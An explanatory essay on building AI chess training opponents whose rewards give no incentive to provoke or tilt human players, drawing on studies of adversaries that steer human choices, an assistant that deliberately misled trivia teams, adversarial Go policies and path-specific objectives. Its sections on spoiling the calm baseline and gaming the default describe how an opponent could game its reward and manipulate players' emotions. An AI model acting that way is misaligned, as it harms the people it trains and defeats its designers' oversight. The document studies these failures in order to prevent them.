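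The adversary needed an accurate model of the target player. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to exploit a simple learning algorithm instead of people. Against their model of human players, it got only 58% target choices, and the adversary designed for people got only 55% against the algorithm. So an opponent trained only against simulated players that never get upset would have no chance to learn provocation. It would need simulated players that tilt or further training on real people. The researchers also warn that a model fitted to ordinary play may predict badly in situations it has not encountered, so a network that had seen only polite games would be a poor guide to how people respond to taunts.

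The go/no-go adversary could not track individual players, so it relied on fading attention, a weakness that most people share.

The adversary that played the investment game for its own earnings exploited trust. In the game, the researchers tripled whatever an investor sent. Before training the adversary, they collected data from 232 people whose partner made random repayments, and these people generally invested more after a generous repayment. If an investor sent very little in the early rounds, the adversary returned up to 75% of the tripled sum to encourage her, then cut its repayments. It earned significantly more from 209 new people than the random partner had.

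These experiments show that a program can steer people's choices, but not that it can do so by upsetting them. The three adversaries exploited people's expectations, concentration and trust, and each could succeed against someone who stayed calm. Investors may have been angry when the repayments stopped, but their anger didn't make the strategy profitable. The method could still produce an opponent that provokes people if the model of human choice had learned how angry people play and the adversary had some way to anger them.

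### Who is easy to steer

In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues examined how adversaries of this kind change people's choices over time. They replaced the large network with one that has only four internal units, which is small enough to map. They then looked for its fixed points, the states at which it settles if the same thing keeps happening. One of these describes a person who keeps choosing an option and getting no reward. This point was at −0.24 on a log-odds scale under ordinary rewards and at +1.11 under an adversary, so the probability of choosing one of the two options rose from about 44% to about 75%. They conclude that the adversary reshapes a person's whole pattern of responses instead of winning one trial at a time.

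They found a similar reversal in the go/no-go task, where the fixed point for no-go pictures moved from −2.81 to +1.32. Behaviour changed less dramatically. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary added only about two errors in 350 trials, whereas a fixed point describes where the network would end up if the same input continued indefinitely.

People differed in how easily the adversary could steer them, and their behaviour beforehand partly predicted it (r = −0.60). The 36% who resisted had been almost indifferent between the options at the start. George and colleagues propose using this to protect people, by fitting a small network to each user's record of choices and raising an alarm when the fixed point drifts outside its natural range. But an opponent could use the same prediction to pick out the easiest targets. The alarm would also need adapting for a training opponent, because a player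 who learns to spot forks, as the training intends, will change her pattern of choices too.

*Learning to Lie* (2026) describes an AI assistant that exploited people's trust through conversation. Teams of three people answered trivia questions with the assistant, not knowing that it was trying to make them fail. It used a model of how their trust in it rose and fell to choose when to mislead them. The assistant harmed the teams' results both with a trust model based on earlier literature and with one learned from data. A training opponent could in principle track a player's frustration in the same way, although this experiment studied deception and not anger.

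### Detecting tilt in order to profit from it

In *Computer Poker Research at LIACC* (2013), Teófilo, Reis and colleagues at the University of Porto described a project to build poker programs that detect when a human opponent is on tilt and exploit it. They pointed out that big losses can harm play, and that big wins can too, by making people overconfident. They planned to test the idea first on programs that simulate emotions and then on people, to measure how much a program gains by detecting its opponent's emotional state. The plan also included software that would let their programs play against people for real money.

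The paper gives no results for the tilt detector, so it shows only that the idea occurred to people who build game-playing programs. They planned to exploit tilt that had arisen anyway, not to cause it. But a program with such a detector would be well placed to cause tilt, because it could try a long pause, a taunt or a humiliating sacrifice and find out within a few moves whether the player was becoming upset, without waiting for her to make an error.

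## Scoring errors against the player's calm play

An opponent would gain nothing by upsetting the player if its reward depended only on how she plays when she is calm. To build such a reward, a designer needs a calm-play model, a program that uses her calm games to predict how likely she is to err in any position. The model's predictions for every position in a game add up to the number of errors she would be expected to make if she were calm.

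### Three rewards

The simplest reward ignores the player's actual errors and pays the opponent for the expected ones:

predicted-error reward = expected calm errors

The invented chess player errs in 40% of fork positions and 5% of routine ones when she is calm. Opponent A gives her 10 fork positions without provoking her and earns 5.5. Opponent C gives her the same positions but provokes her, and it also earns 5.5. Opponent B provokes her but sets up only 2 forks, so it earns 2.7. Provocation no longer raises the reward, but it doesn't lower it either. If C had picked up taunting by imitating human chat, this reward would not train it to stop.

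An excess penalty makes provocation costly. It pays for actual errors but charges the opponent k points for each error above the calm baseline:

excess = max(0, actual errors − expected calm errors)

reward = actual errors − k × excess

The excess is 0 for A, 7.8 for B and 7 for C. The value of k then decides who earns most.

| Penalty per excess error (k) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain count) | 5.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
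| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | −5.1 | −1.5 |

Each error caused by provocation adds one point and subtracts k points, so provocation lowers the opponent's score only if k is above 1. When k is 1, the opponent earns the same as it would from the predicted-error reward.

These figures are averages, and even a calm player's errors vary from game to game. Against A, her error count has a standard deviation of about 2, so A would show some excess in nearly half its games by chance. With k = 2, A would lose about 1.6 points a game this way. Averaging the excess over 25 games before applying the penalty reduces the loss to about 0.3 points a game, but makes it harder for the training procedure to link the penalty to the behaviour that caused it.

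More seriously, the penalty can also apply when the opponent exposes a real skill gap that the calm-play model has missed. Suppose the player is also weak in rook endings and errs in 40% of them, but the model predicts 5%. An opponent that steers her into 10 rook endings causes 4 errors where the model predicted 0.5. With k = 2, those positions earn it 4 − 2 × 3.5 = −3 points. The predicted-error reward would give it 0.5 points for them, no more than for 10 routine positions. So both rewards work best for weaknesses that somebody has already found.

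The repeat reward avoids this by testing the player again after a rest. It gives the opponent one point for each error she repeats in the same position. *Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test from the 1970s and 1980s. Education researchers gave pupils the same questions on several occasions and counted an error as careless if the pupil answered that question correctly another time.

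The repeat reward still pays for provocation, though. If the player's chance of erring on the second occasion is simply her calm error rate, the opponents can expect:

- A: 10 × 0.40 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1.7
- B: 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 + 38 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.9
- C: 10 × 0.50 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 2.4

C earns about 40% more than A because an upset player makes more errors the first time, which gives her more chances to repeat one. This advantage would disappear if she always made errors in certain positions and never in others, but *Learning to Imitate with Less* points out that a player doesn't always make the same decision in the same position.

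The designer can remove the advantage of upsetting the player by retesting her on a random sample of all the positions, including those she got right, and rewarding the opponent only for errors in the retest. The expected reward is then proportional to her calm errors, and no model is needed. But she may remember the position or have studied it since, which would lower the opponent's reward because she had learned something. New positions of the same kind would reduce the effect of memory, but not of learning. Retests also take up the player's time and delay the opponent's reward.

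### Predicting one player's errors

The predicted-error reward and the excess penalty both need a number for each position. A network that predicts human moves can supply it. The designer has an engine mark which legal moves are errors, then adds up the probabilities that the network gives to those moves:

chance of an error = sum of the predicted probabilities of all moves that are errors

A designer who has none of the player's games can start with a network trained on many people. *Chessformer* describes one such network, Maia-3, whose training games were balanced so that every skill level counted equally. The designer still has to adapt the network to the player's weaknesses.

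McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, adapted the original Maia to 400 individual players by continuing its training on each person's own games. The accuracy of these personal networks depended heavily on the number of games available. For players with 1,000 games, they predicted 49.7% of moves, compared with 52.7% for the best-matching general network. With 5,000 games, the personal networks predicted 55.0% and the general network 53.2%. With 40,000 games, the figures were 58.0% and 52.8%.

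The personal networks also partly captured the errors particular to each person. Given 100 games by an unknown member of the group, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify the player 98.3% of the time by checking whose network predicted the moves best. When they used only moves that lowered the player's winning chances by more than ten percentage points, accuracy rose slightly to 98.9%. They suggest training people on the blunders to which their personal network gave a higher probability than the general one did, since other players tend to avoid these errors. A training opponent should look for similar errors. However, the personal networks predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones.

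Few people have played 5,000 games, and most who have probably couldn't say which ones they played calmly. *Learning to Imitate with Less* models a new player from about 20 games. It describes each player by a list of numbers that adjusts a shared network. The researchers first trained the network on people with long records, then found those whose play most resembled the new player's. They blended those people's numbers and refined the result on the new player's games. The adjusted network predicted 53.2% of moves, compared with 51.5% for the unadjusted one. Using about 500 games instead of 20 raised accuracy only to 53.7%. A designer might therefore need only a few dozen games, few enough to ask the player whether they were calm in each one.

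Predicting more moves correctly doesn't guarantee a good calm baseline. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) criticises move-prediction accuracy as a measure because it penalises the natural variation in how people play. A designer needs the predicted error rates to be right on average, but a network can predict more moves correctly and still get those rates wrong. Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders and says that all earlier human chess models have the same fault. He argues that this happens because blunders are rare, so a network trained to predict common behaviour favours sensible moves.

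That explanation fits a network's single most likely move better than its full set of probabilities. When Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from their network's probabilities, it blundered almost exactly as often as people in severe time trouble. It could do this only because it had the clock as an input. An otherwise similar network without the clock played too badly when people had plenty of time and too well when they were nearly out of it, because it had learned an average of how people play in both situations.

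A network trained on a mixture of calm and upset games would make the same mistake about mood. If the invented player were upset in a fifth of her recorded games, her apparent error rate would be 42% in fork positions and 9% in routine ones, raising her expected errors against C from 5.5 to 6.9 and lowering C's excess from 7 to 5.6. The published networks have this flaw, at least in part because their developers had no way to sort games by mood. Several developers removed moves made in time trouble, but none removed moves made in anger.

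Adding more inputs can make the problem worse. Otter uses the last 20 moves, and cutting these to 5 keeps 84% of the total gain from history and clock information. Those moves may include a blunder the player has just made because she was upset. A network that has learned that one blunder often follows another would then predict more errors, and the opponent's excess would shrink.

The clock causes a similar problem. On the same boards, Dziwniel and Lu's network blundered about a quarter more often with time-trouble timing than with comfortable timing. If the model is given the true clock, an opponent rewarded for predicted errors could therefore get that much more reward by putting the player in time trouble. The designer can prevent this by giving the model the clock and recent pace that the player would normally have at that stage of a game.

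A small effect also takes many games to detect. If provocation raised her error rates by a fifth, as the Pepper experiment loosely suggests, C would cause 1.1 extra errors a game. Even with a perfect baseline, that excess would take about 13 games to reach twice its standard error.

### Telling calm play from upset play

A designer could ask the player after each game whether anything upset her and fit the model only to the games she says were calm. This is easy to do, but she may not notice or admit that she was upset, and her mood may change halfway through a game.

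Hidden-state models are designed to infer such changes from behaviour. They assume that a person switches between a few states that can't be observed directly, each with its own pattern of choices. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice Alternate Between Discrete Strategies During Perceptual Decision-Making*, fitted such models to data from experiments with mice and people. The mice had one engaged state, in which their choices closely followed what they saw, and several biased states, in which they often erred. The states typically lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, so errors that had looked like random lapses mostly came in spells.

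The same reasoning applies to chess. Suppose the model starts with a 90% chance that the invented player is calm. An error in a routine position is five times as likely when she is upset (25% against 5%), so one error lowers the chance that she is calm to 64%, and a second lowers it to 26%. An error in a fork position only lowers it from 90% to 88%, because she often errs there even when calm. A full model would also allow for her mood changing between moves.

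This calculation depends on already knowing how she plays when calm. If she has an undiscovered weakness in rook endings, a run of errors in one ending will make it look as if she was upset, and the designer may throw out the games that would have revealed the weakness. The designer can use a model to find periods when she played worse than usual, but her errors alone don't show whether she was furious, tired or distracted.

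The player's face, her voice or how hard she hits the keys could also help to identify the emotion. But since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines and doesn't extend it to general monitoring of stress. A school therefore could not use a webcam to decide which of a pupil's chess games were calm, even to stop the opponent from upsetting her.

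The guidelines apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, which includes faces, voices and typing rhythm but not the content of written messages. The Act's recitals also distinguish emotions from physical states such as tiredness. The ban doesn't cover a player training at home on her own initiative. However, the Act still treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever deploys it to tell the people affected.

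Comparing errors with a calm baseline is probably still legal in a school, because it needs only the moves and an engine and does not have to label an emotion. A hidden-state model that labels a pupil "angry" is legally riskier. The Act's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify people from their chess moves alone. Courts have not yet tested whether chess moves count as biometric data. A cautious designer would have the software report "more errors than expected" and ask the pupil how she feels.

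### Careless errors in tutoring systems

Designers of tutoring software face a related problem. A pupil who gets a sum wrong may not understand it or may have been careless, and the software should respond differently in each case. In 2008, Baker, Corbett and Aleven proposed a formula called contextual slip, which uses the pupil's next two answers on the same skill to judge the first:

chance that a wrong answer was a slip = chance that the pupil already knew the skill, given her next two answers

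The chance that she knew the skill comes from Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a method that updates an estimate of a pupil's knowledge after every answer. In an invented example, the estimate is 60% before counting the next two answers. A pupil who knows the skill gets a question wrong 10% of the time, one who doesn't know it guesses correctly 20% of the time, and there is a 10% chance of learning it between questions. The chance that the first error was a slip rises to 90% if both later answers are right and falls to 3% if both are wrong.

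For a training opponent, the questions would be positions that test the same skill. A player who misses one fork and finds the next two probably slipped, so the opponent would earn little for the miss. But anger can last longer than three positions. If the opponent keeps her upset and she misses all three forks, the formula will treat the first miss as missing knowledge and give the opponent the full reward, so it would discourage only brief provocation.

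Chess positions also rarely test only one skill. Zhang and colleagues call this the formula's most serious limitation, because the next two questions may share only some of the skills needed for the first. They built a rival three-step detector that can handle questions involving several skills.

1. It estimates how likely the pupil is to answer correctly from the number of questions on the relevant skills that she has previously got right and wrong.
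2. It fits a formula that predicts correct answers from this estimate and 17 other features, such as how long she took, how her speed compared with other pupils' and how she had to enter her answer.
3. For each wrong answer, it takes the part of the prediction that comes from those 17 features and reverses it. The more they pointed towards an error, the more careless the error counts as being.

Contextual slip counts an error as careless if the pupil had the knowledge, while the rival detector counts it as careless if it goes with certain behaviour, whether or not the pupil had the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on records from Decimal Point, a game that teaches decimals, in which 181 middle-school pupils gave 16,649 answers. Contextual slip could score 4,880 of the 6,008 wrong answers, because it can't judge the last two questions on each skill.

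| | Contextual slip | Rival detector |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that an error was careless | 47% | 47% |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 37 points | 3.5 points |
| Link to test score after the game | Positive (p = 0.002) | Negative (p = 0.02) |
| Link to test score about a week later | Positive (p = 0.02) | Negative, not significant (p = 0.12) |
| Correlation with confusion or frustration | −0.87 | +0.27 |

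The two detectors produced almost identical averages but disagreed about which errors were careless (their scores correlated at −0.21). Their scores were also related to test scores in opposite directions, after controlling for how much each pupil knew by the end of the game. A designer using contextual slip would conclude that careless pupils tend to do well on the test, while one using the rival detector would conclude that they tend to do badly.

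Zhang and colleagues had no independent record of which errors were careless, so they couldn't say which detector was right. They note that outside observers have been unable to identify carelessness confidently from recordings, and they suggest asking pupils about an error immediately after they make it. The rival detector also rated most errors as between 40% and 60% likely to be careless, so a reward based on it would treat nearly all errors alike.

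The last row of the table matters most for a training opponent. With contextual slip, the pupils who were most often confused or frustrated had the fewest careless errors, so a reward that discounted careless errors would have been highest for these pupils' errors. That may be correct, because confused pupils often lack the knowledge. But the game's measure combined confusion with frustration, and only frustration is a warning sign of provocation. Neither detector was built to find errors caused by emotion, and their disagreement shows how much a reward could depend on how careless errors are defined.

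### Spoiling the baseline

The errors in the calm-play model discussed so far have been accidental, but an opponent that gets more reward when the model is wrong also has an incentive to make it wrong.

The easiest way for an opponent to avoid the penalty is to upset the player while the designer is recording her calm play. If C provokes her during those games, the recorded error rates will be 50% in fork positions and 25% in routine ones. The model will then predict 12.5 errors a game against C, and C's excess will fall from 7 to 0, so C can keep provoking her without penalty. The predicted-error reward also fails, because it would now give C 12.5 points instead of 5.5.

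C could also do this gradually if the designer keeps updating the baseline with new games. Suppose each game moves the expected number of errors a tenth of the way towards the latest count. C's average excess would start at 7 and drop below 1 after 19 games, and by then the system would be treating her upset play as normal.

The designer can record the baseline against a different opponent, one with no stake in the result, but has to measure it again from time to time because the player should be improving. Suppose the baseline stays fixed while her calm error rate in fork positions drops from 40% to 20%. She will make 3.5 errors a game against A, while the old baseline will still predict 5.5. The predicted-error reward would then keep rewarding the opponent for a weakness she has largely overcome, and the opponent could provoke two errors a game without incurring the excess penalty. The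 new measurements must come from games that the training opponent can't influence, played long enough after its last game for any anger to fade.

### Errors that look calm

An opponent can also cause errors by making the player bored or overconfident, and software that checks only for signs of anger would miss this.

The excess penalty can catch these errors without recognising the emotion if the baseline comes from attentive play. Suppose boredom raises the player's error rate in routine positions from 5% to 10% and changes nothing else. An opponent that sets up 10 forks and bores her would cause 7 errors a game instead of 5.5. With k = 2, it would earn 4 points, less than A. But an excess of 1.5 errors is much harder to detect than C's excess of 7. The average excess would take about nine games to reach twice its standard error.

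The penalty fails if games in which the player was bored enter the baseline because they look calm. This is likely if the designer selects calm games by the absence of insults, raised voices or angry messages. It would help to ask the player whether she was concentrating as well as whether anything had upset her. Overconfidence is harder to deal with, because a player who has just won five games may honestly report that she feels great.

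An opponent can also offset provoked errors against positions where the player does better than the model expects. If the model predicts two errors too many in the endgame, the opponent can provoke two extra errors in the opening and the total for the game will still match the prediction. Calculating the excess separately for each kind of position would prevent this, but each calculation would use fewer moves and so be more affected by luck.

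### Finding positions where the model is wrong

An opponent that can't change the baseline may still find positions where the baseline is inaccurate. The predicted-error reward is especially vulnerable because the opponent can collect it without the player making an error. Suppose there are 100 kinds of position, the player errs 10% of the time in each, and the model's estimates are off at random with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of the 100 estimates will typically be between 22% and 23%. An opponent that learns to steer games toward that kind of position will earn more than twice the reward it should, without exposing any particular weakness.

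In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go much better than any human. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to see how it would respond, but otherwise could only make ordinary moves. The adversaries were weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat them, but they beat KataGo by leading it into positions that it badly misjudged.

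The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it exploited a different weakness. It lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring-shaped group of stones, and it won 95.7% of games even when KataGo searched enough to be far stronger than the best humans.

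Later defences have had limited success. Wang and colleagues found that the ring weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that its developers had trained to resist the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeating rounds of attack and retraining, and using a different type of network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring attack.

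A calm-play model seems easier to exploit than KataGo. The best personal networks predict a little over half of a player's moves, and the designer may have only a few dozen calm games to correct them with. An opponent that trains against a fixed model is in much the same position as the Go adversaries. Testing it on a simulated player built from the same model would hide the problem, because the simulated player would make exactly the errors that the model predicts. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary for steering people's choices did better against its model of people (76%) than against real people (70%).

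Two differences favour the designer. The Go adversaries could practise against their target as often as they liked, while an opponent that learns only from real people gets far fewer games. That opponent also needs the player's cooperation to reach a strange position, since she chooses half the moves. But a second calm-play model may add little protection. The attack on KataGo also worked against other strong Go programs without further training, so models built from similar data may share the same blind spots.

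Testing the player is a better check. The designer can take positions from the trained opponent's games, give them to the player when she is rested, and compare her errors with the model's predictions. If the model predicts a 22.5% error rate in those positions but the true rate is 10%, a test of 60 positions should produce about 6 errors instead of 13 or 14. If the model were right, a result that low would occur in only about one test in a hundred. The positions have to come from the opponent's latest games, because a model that was accurate on the player's old games may be wrong about the positions the opponent has learned to lead her into.

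## Paying only for effects that do not pass through the player's emotions

A designer can also separate the two kinds of error by the route through which the opponent causes them. The opponent's actions change the position, and some positions are harder than others. They can also change the player's emotional state, which affects how well she plays in any position. In a small causal diagram, where each arrow means "affects", the two routes are:

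opponent's action → position → errors

opponent's action → emotional state → errors

The idea is to credit the opponent with errors that come by the first route and ignore those that come by the second.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the standard definitions. One of its examples is a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill could raise the risk directly while lowering it indirectly.

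An effect is always relative to some alternative. For opponent C, let the alternative be a neutral opponent that doesn't provoke the player and gives her 4 hard positions and 36 routine ones. The invented player's error rates (40% and 5% when calm, 50% and 25% when upset) give four possible totals for a game:

| | Calm | Upset |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral opponent's positions | 3.4 | 11.0 |
| C's positions | 5.5 | 12.5 |

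The neutral opponent leaves her calm, so she makes 3.4 errors against it. She makes 12.5 against C. The effects of playing C instead of the neutral opponent are:

- Total effect: change both the positions and the mood. 12.5 − 3.4 = 9.1
- Direct effect: change the positions but keep the mood she would have had against the neutral opponent. 5.5 − 3.4 = 2.1
- Indirect effect: keep the neutral opponent's positions but give her the mood she would have had against C. 11.0 − 3.4 = 7.6

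The direct and indirect effects add up to 9.7, which is 0.6 more than the total, because the two routes interact. C creates six more hard positions than the neutral opponent, and each one adds 0.35 errors if the player is calm but only 0.25 if she is upset. The interaction is therefore 6 × (0.25 − 0.35) = −0.6.

Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect in linear systems but may not in nonlinear ones. A designer who subtracted C's indirect effect from its total effect would get 1.5 instead of 2.1. The correct calculation subtracts the 7 errors that C's provocation adds in C's own positions, the excess over the calm baseline from the previous section.

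The same calculation for all three opponents gives:

| Opponent | Total | Direct | Indirect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7.1 | −0.7 | 7.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 9.1 | 2.1 | 7.6 | −0.6 |

A reward equal to the direct effect ranks A and C equally and B last. In this example it equals the predicted-error reward minus 3.4, so it has the same strengths and likewise misses skill gaps that nobody has found.

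The two rewards differ if the player isn't always calm against the neutral opponent. Suppose ordinary play upsets her in one game in ten. The direct effect is then averaged over her usual moods: 0.9 × 2.1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.04. Pearl calls this the natural direct effect. A controlled direct effect instead sets everybody's mood to one chosen level. The natural version suits a designer who wants to know how the player would do in her ordinary state, including on bad days.

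### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned these definitions into a way of training AI systems. They start from the idea of delicate state, which is any part of the environment that is both subtle (a designer would struggle to write a suitable reward for it) and manipulable (deliberate action can easily do harm through it). One of their examples is a person's political beliefs.

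A player's emotional state seems to meet both conditions. Some frustration is a normal part of learning, so it is hard to specify how frustrated a learner should be on move 20. An opponent could also try to upset the player in many ways.

A system has a control incentive over a variable if it could change its reward by setting that variable independently. This is possible only if the causal diagram has a chain of arrows from the system's action, through that variable, to the reward. If the reward is a plain count of the player's errors, the diagram contains the chain *action → emotional state → errors → reward*. The opponent can still cause errors by upsetting the player under a path-specific objective, but the objective removes this effect from the reward calculation in three steps.

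1. The designer chooses a default action, such as the move a neutral opponent would make without any chat.
2. The designer estimates how the delicate state would develop after the default action.
3. The designer calculates the reward for the opponent's real action as if the delicate state had developed in that way.

For a training opponent, the result is:

credit = errors after the real action, given the default mood − errors after the default action, given the default mood

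The opponent can no longer raise its reward by upsetting the player, because the calculation uses the default mood whatever the opponent does. The second term is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best in a single decision.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to fill in the default mood.

| Baseline | General method | Example for a chess player |
|---|---|---|
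| Policy | Simulate what would happen under a trustworthy policy | Simulate a neutral opponent playing on from here and track the simulated player's mood |
| State | Use a rule for how the state usually changes | Assume that any frustration fades by a tenth each move |
| Fixed | Keep the state as it is now | Assume that she stays exactly as calm or upset as she is |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. In all three, the default mood must not depend on the opponent's action, even indirectly, or the opponent will again have an incentive to control the player's mood.

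### An ice cream and a recommender

They first tested the method in a tiny grid world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path always works but earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can clear the short path by pushing the person into the river.

An ordinary agent barges the person off the path and collects a reward of 10. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated the person's position as delicate and used the fixed baseline, so they calculated the agent's reward as though the person were still on the path. The agent then gained nothing by barging and took the long path. They also tried an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time. If it accidentally knocked the person into the river, it took the short path afterwards. A path-specific objective therefore removes the agent's reason to cause a change but still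 lets it exploit one that has already happened.

That flexibility is less attractive in a training opponent. All three baselines start from the player's present mood, so the opponent would earn no reward for making her furious. But if she were already furious, it could learn to exploit her anger, much as the poker researchers at Porto planned to do.

The second experiment simulated a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender received a reward of 1 for each click. Clicking made users more likely to return, and seeing a topic made them more interested in it. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful ones. This favoured recommenders that made their users' tastes more predictable.

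Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated preferences as delicate but let recommenders influence loyalty, since they can earn it by giving good service. They applied each baseline to the scores that decided which recommenders to copy. Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the others. The recommenders remained about as accurate as before, and loyalty changed at about the same rate.

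However, the drift continued. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users grew to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender showed them the same topics more often, so it changed their tastes faster, even though it had no incentive to.

They also tested an earlier remedy, regularly moving recommenders to different groups of users so that they benefit less from changes they have caused. This slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end, because it made the recommenders more accurate. A designer could similarly rotate opponents between players, so that none stays long enough to benefit from the anger it causes, but the simulation is a reason to test this over a long period before trusting it.

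### Measuring the direct effect

The recommender's designers wrote the simulation, so they could calculate the default state. A designer working with real players has to estimate it from their games.

For a single decision, this is possible under some conditions. Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, studied how to choose the best of several actions while ignoring whatever part of their effect passes through an intermediate variable. With mood as that variable, their formula becomes:

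expected errors at the default mood = sum over moods of (average errors against this opponent in that mood × share of games in that mood against the neutral opponent)

Suppose C's taunts fail to upset the player in 10 of 100 games, and she averages 5.5 errors in those 10. If the neutral opponent never upsets her, only these calm games count, and the formula gives the correct direct effect for C, 2.1. But with 10 games, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.6. The more often an opponent upsets the player, the less information a designer has about its direct effect. If C's taunts always worked, there would be no calm games and the formula would give no answer.

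The formula also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the player's mood and her errors. Tiredness could easily affect both. If she is easier to upset and plays worse when she is tired, she will mostly have been rested in the games where she stayed calm, and the estimate will be too low. Shrivastava and colleagues note that the data alone can't test this assumption.

They tested their method on records of about 3.2 million online advertisements. Removing the effect of an advertisement's place on the page changed which one was best. The advertisement with the highest click rate had appeared in the top slot 23.7% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the one that replaced it as the best. So ignoring one route can change which action is best, as it does for opponents A and B. But their algorithm typically needed about 13,000 samples to pick the best of ten advertisements with 95% confidence.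 Chess errors are far more common than clicks, so a training opponent should need fewer samples, but a single player may still not provide enough games.

*Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) describes earlier work that used these methods similarly in medicine, to choose an HIV treatment for its effect on patients' immune cells while holding their adherence to the medication at the level expected under a reference treatment. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how much of a tutoring system's effect on exam results came through engagement, measured by the time pupils spent and their number of attempts. It also calculates how strongly unmeasured causes of engagement and exam results would have to be correlated to reduce the estimated indirect effect to zero. A designer could do the same calculation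 for mood, although it would only show how sensitive the estimate was to such a correlation.

### Why longer games are harder

The problem becomes much worse after the first move. Suppose the opponent wins a knight with a fork on move 15. The player's new position is harder to play, and the opponent should get credit for that. Losing the knight also annoys her, and the opponent should get no credit for that. The diagram now needs a third route:

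opponent's action → position → emotional state → errors

The position on move 15 now lies on one route that counts toward the reward and another that doesn't. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. To find the direct effect on her errors at move 20, the designer would have to see how she plays a knight down but in the mood she would have been in had she kept the knight. She can't be in both situations at once, and randomly assigning players to opponents doesn't help because each player still experiences only one of them.

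Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that experiments can't identify their path-specific effects beyond a single time step. In a simulation, the designer can avoid this problem by running both versions of the game with the same random numbers and combining the board from one with the mood from the other. The result then depends on how accurately the simulation models the player's anger. A designer could also show the real player the position as a puzzle on another day. This removes the annoyance of losing the knight, but also anything she had learned about the position by playing the game up to that point.

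Extra assumptions can fill the gap. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) gives one set, which includes the assumption that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds. For the chess player, this might mean that knowing how upset she would have been with her knight would not further help predict how well she would play without it. That is hard to believe of someone with a short temper, and no experiment could check it. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops four strategies for cases in which important causes are also unmeasured, using other variables as proxies. The time of day might be a proxy for tiredness. These methods make better use of the available data, but a designer has to defend the assumptions that replace the impossible measurement.

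### Upsetting the player by accident

Even a perfectly measured path-specific objective would remove only the opponent's incentive to upset the player. The opponent could still upset her while doing something else.

Whether this matters depends on what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. A delicate state is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to do harm through it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling. The simulated users' preferences were not stable, because even random recommendations changed them.

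A player's mood probably isn't very stable either, because losing to a good move can be upsetting. Suppose each fork the invented player misses has a 10% chance of upsetting her. Opponent A, which gives her 10 forks and never provokes her, would upset her in about a third of its games, and the neutral opponent, with its 4 forks, in about 15%. The difference is a side effect of A's skill at finding her weakness, and it will probably grow as A improves. The path-specific objective doesn't reward A for upsetting her this way, but it gives A no reason to avoid it.

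Like the predicted-error reward, this reward doesn't penalise deliberate provocation, so C earns the same 2.1 as A. A designer who wants the player to stay reasonably calm has to add a penalty for upsetting her or limit what the opponent can do. But a penalty brings back the problem that path-specific objectives were meant to avoid, because the designer must decide how upset the player can acceptably get.

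### Gaming the default

The designer's choice of default can give an opponent new ways to game the reward. Suppose the designer uses the fixed baseline, recording the player's mood at the start of each game and assuming it doesn't change. The opponent could then taunt her after the last move so she starts the next game upset, and her anger would become the baseline for that game.

This increases the total reward if the training procedure adds up rewards over several games and the designer has dropped the second term of the credit formula because it doesn't affect any single decision. C's positions would then earn 12.5 points in the second game instead of 5.5. If the designer keeps the second term, C earns only 12.5 − 11.0 = 1.5, compared with 2.1 for a player who starts calm, and the incentive disappears.

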